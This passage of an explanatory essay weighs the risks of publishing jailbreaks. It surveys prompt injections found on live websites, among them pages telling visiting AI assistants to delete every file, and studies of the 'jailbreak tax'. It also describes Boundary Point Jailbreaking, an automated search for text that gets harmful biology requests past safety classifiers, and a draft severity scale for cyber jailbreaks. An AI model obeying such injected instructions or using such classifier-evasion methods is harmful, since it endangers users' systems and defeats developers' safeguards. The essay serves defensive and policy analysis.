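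These tools let people use published techniques they couldn't have applied on their own, which widens the Goldilocks zone. But Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden text regularly or on a large scale, and it doubted that AI agents would process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. It suspected that most criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works well. Proofpoint sells email security, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat, so its finding that large-scale use had not begun is the more persuasive part of the report.

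### Injections on live websites

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections and found that many of the apparent ones were examples in research papers, blog posts and other teaching material. After removing these, its researchers found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine tricks and some malicious instructions.

Malicious prompt injections on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told the visitor's AI assistant to delete every file on the machine, but Google thought such a simple injection was unlikely to succeed. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals experimenting or joking, and they had not copied the advanced methods in recent research.

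*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 15,300 confirmed injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 13 per million. Of these injections, 99% simply tried to override the AI system's task, as Riley Goodside's translation example did in 2022, and 43% strengthened the instruction with language typical of jailbreaks. Most were hidden from human visitors. The paper describes them partly as website owners responding to AI agents that visit their pages, so some people who use this attack may regard themselves as defenders.

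Website authors were therefore using a technique that had been public for years, though it is easy to reinvent. Neither survey can establish how much harm followed, because a scan of web pages counts instructions and not the agents that obeyed them. SecurityWeek reports that Google's scan looked for known injection patterns, so it could have missed an original attack. The scan also left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

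Across these cases, the attackers whose methods are known mostly used simple techniques, many of them years old. Another description of such a technique would probably have helped them little, but a reliable, ready-made attack could have helped much more, since Boko Haram's members had to take lessons and forum users kept asking for jailbreaks that still worked.

### The jailbreak tax

How much a published jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on the quality of the answers. A model that has to decode a strange cipher or play an elaborate character might make more mistakes. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" in a 2025 paper. It is usually expressed as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

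tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the tax is 20/80, or 25%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions on mathematics and biology. The loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing for many-shot jailbreaking to over 90% for methods in which another model repeatedly rewords the request. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because an attacker who got past the safeguards might receive a useless answer.

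In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported much less comforting results in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless but difficult science questions, mostly in biology, so that they could mark the answers without producing dangerous material. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

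| Model | Average tax |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking | 7.7% |

Ciphers explain much of the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used one, and the larger models could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without one. An attacker may therefore get better help from a jailbroken leading model than from a weaker model with no safeguards.

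The two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. The highest taxes in 2025 came from rewording attacks, which can lose the meaning of the original question, as JailMeter's tests also indicated. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which leave the question intact or encode it. But they used the same jailbreaks on every model, so their comparison is good evidence that the tax shrinks as models improve.

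The jailbreak tax, meaning the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken, still averaged 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, where the model worked as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. An attacker who wants a few facts would hardly notice the tax, but one who wants a model to carry out a whole project might. The study covers only Claude models and assumes that results on harmless questions apply to harmful ones.

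Most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the quality of their answers matters mainly on less protected products. The important exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Xander Davies and colleagues published in 2026. It uses a program to search for text that stops a classifier from flagging a request when placed in front of it. The classifiers let through 92% to 100% of exchanges based on 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and the jailbreak tax was under 5%. The pass rates could include exchanges in which the model itself refused, so they don't show how often an attacker would get a useful answer.

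Of the 28 jailbreaks, seven came from research papers and one came from a post by Pliny. These eight include simple ciphers that are years old as well as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest attack in the set. So you can tell very little about how dangerous an attack is from whether it is public. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release, and researchers deciding what to publish shouldn't count on it either.

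### Automated attackers

Software can now automate much of the work of using a published technique. A program can combine published techniques, send the resulting prompts to a model, keep the promising ones and revise them. FAR.AI's random search and Franco's tree search, described earlier, both work from published ideas, and the tools Proofpoint found for sale do this more crudely for criminals.

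This lets people with less skill apply a published technique, because they no longer have to adapt it themselves, and it makes blocking published texts less useful. In a single run, Boundary Point Jailbreaking produced 135 different texts to put in front of requests. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that the ones that best evaded the classifier made the model's answers worse. If a developer blocked all 135, an attacker with enough resources could run the search again.

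Automated tools don't yet appear able to find every technique by themselves. In tests by He and colleagues, two such tools mostly reworded a few techniques they had already found, so a varied catalogue could still supply techniques they would have missed. Secrecy could eventually become pointless if programs found every technique without a catalogue.

Developers can run an automated attacker against their own model before release, as often as they like, while an outsider has to send thousands of suspicious requests to a live product and risk a ban. Outsiders can reduce the chance of a ban by practising on open models, so publishing a working attack program is riskier than describing how it works, at least until the developers of the affected models have had time to run it themselves.

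### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A researcher and a developer who agree on all this may still disagree about how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with several partners, for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

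The grader first scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that goes far beyond an attacker's existing tools, especially if it speeds up experts | Nothing the attacker couldn't already get elsewhere |
| Breadth | Working on many targets or kinds of attack | Working on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needing little effort or skill with language models to turn the method into a working attack | No zero point defined in the draft's description |
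| Discoverability | Being public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Needing months of specialist work to find, or staying confidential with a trusted reporter |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The grader may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the developer has no fix in sight or if the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

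Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java applications use. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbreak made a model find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the rating would both be zero, because the flaw is famous and attackers could find it with any scanner.

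Under this scale, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity only if the jailbreak lets attackers do something new. If a free scanner can already do the same thing, the jailbreak's discoverability doesn't matter. The scale thus reflects Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers would have had anyway. The technique in the Amazon report would probably rate very low, since Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

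The rating measures how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so it can fall to zero while the overall danger rises. If an open model gains the ability to find a dangerous class of flaws, jailbreaks that unlock the same ability in Claude will drop to CJS-0, even though attackers in general have become more capable. The rating is still the right measure for deciding whether to keep a jailbreak secret.

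The scale may also undervalue help to beginners. It gives the highest capability score to expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, but beginners are the most likely to depend on a published prompt, and they greatly outnumber experts. The ease-of-weaponisation score partly addresses this, but it measures skill with language models, not skill at hacking.

### Developers as graders

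Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object that developers grade flaws in their own products. They make the same objection to the bounty programmes. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

The rule against lowering a provisional level offers limited protection because a developer can still choose low scores on the four axes. The capability score matters most, since a zero there cancels the other scores. A developer could get that zero by comparing its model with a very capable rival that few attackers can use, or by testing only easy examples. The independent appeals and clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would make this harder.

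Outsiders could check this score without seeing the jailbreak. If a developer states which flaws its model found and which other models can also find them, anyone with access to those models can repeat the comparison. Anthropic named the models it used after the Amazon report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A published list of the tested flaws would let others check a score of zero.
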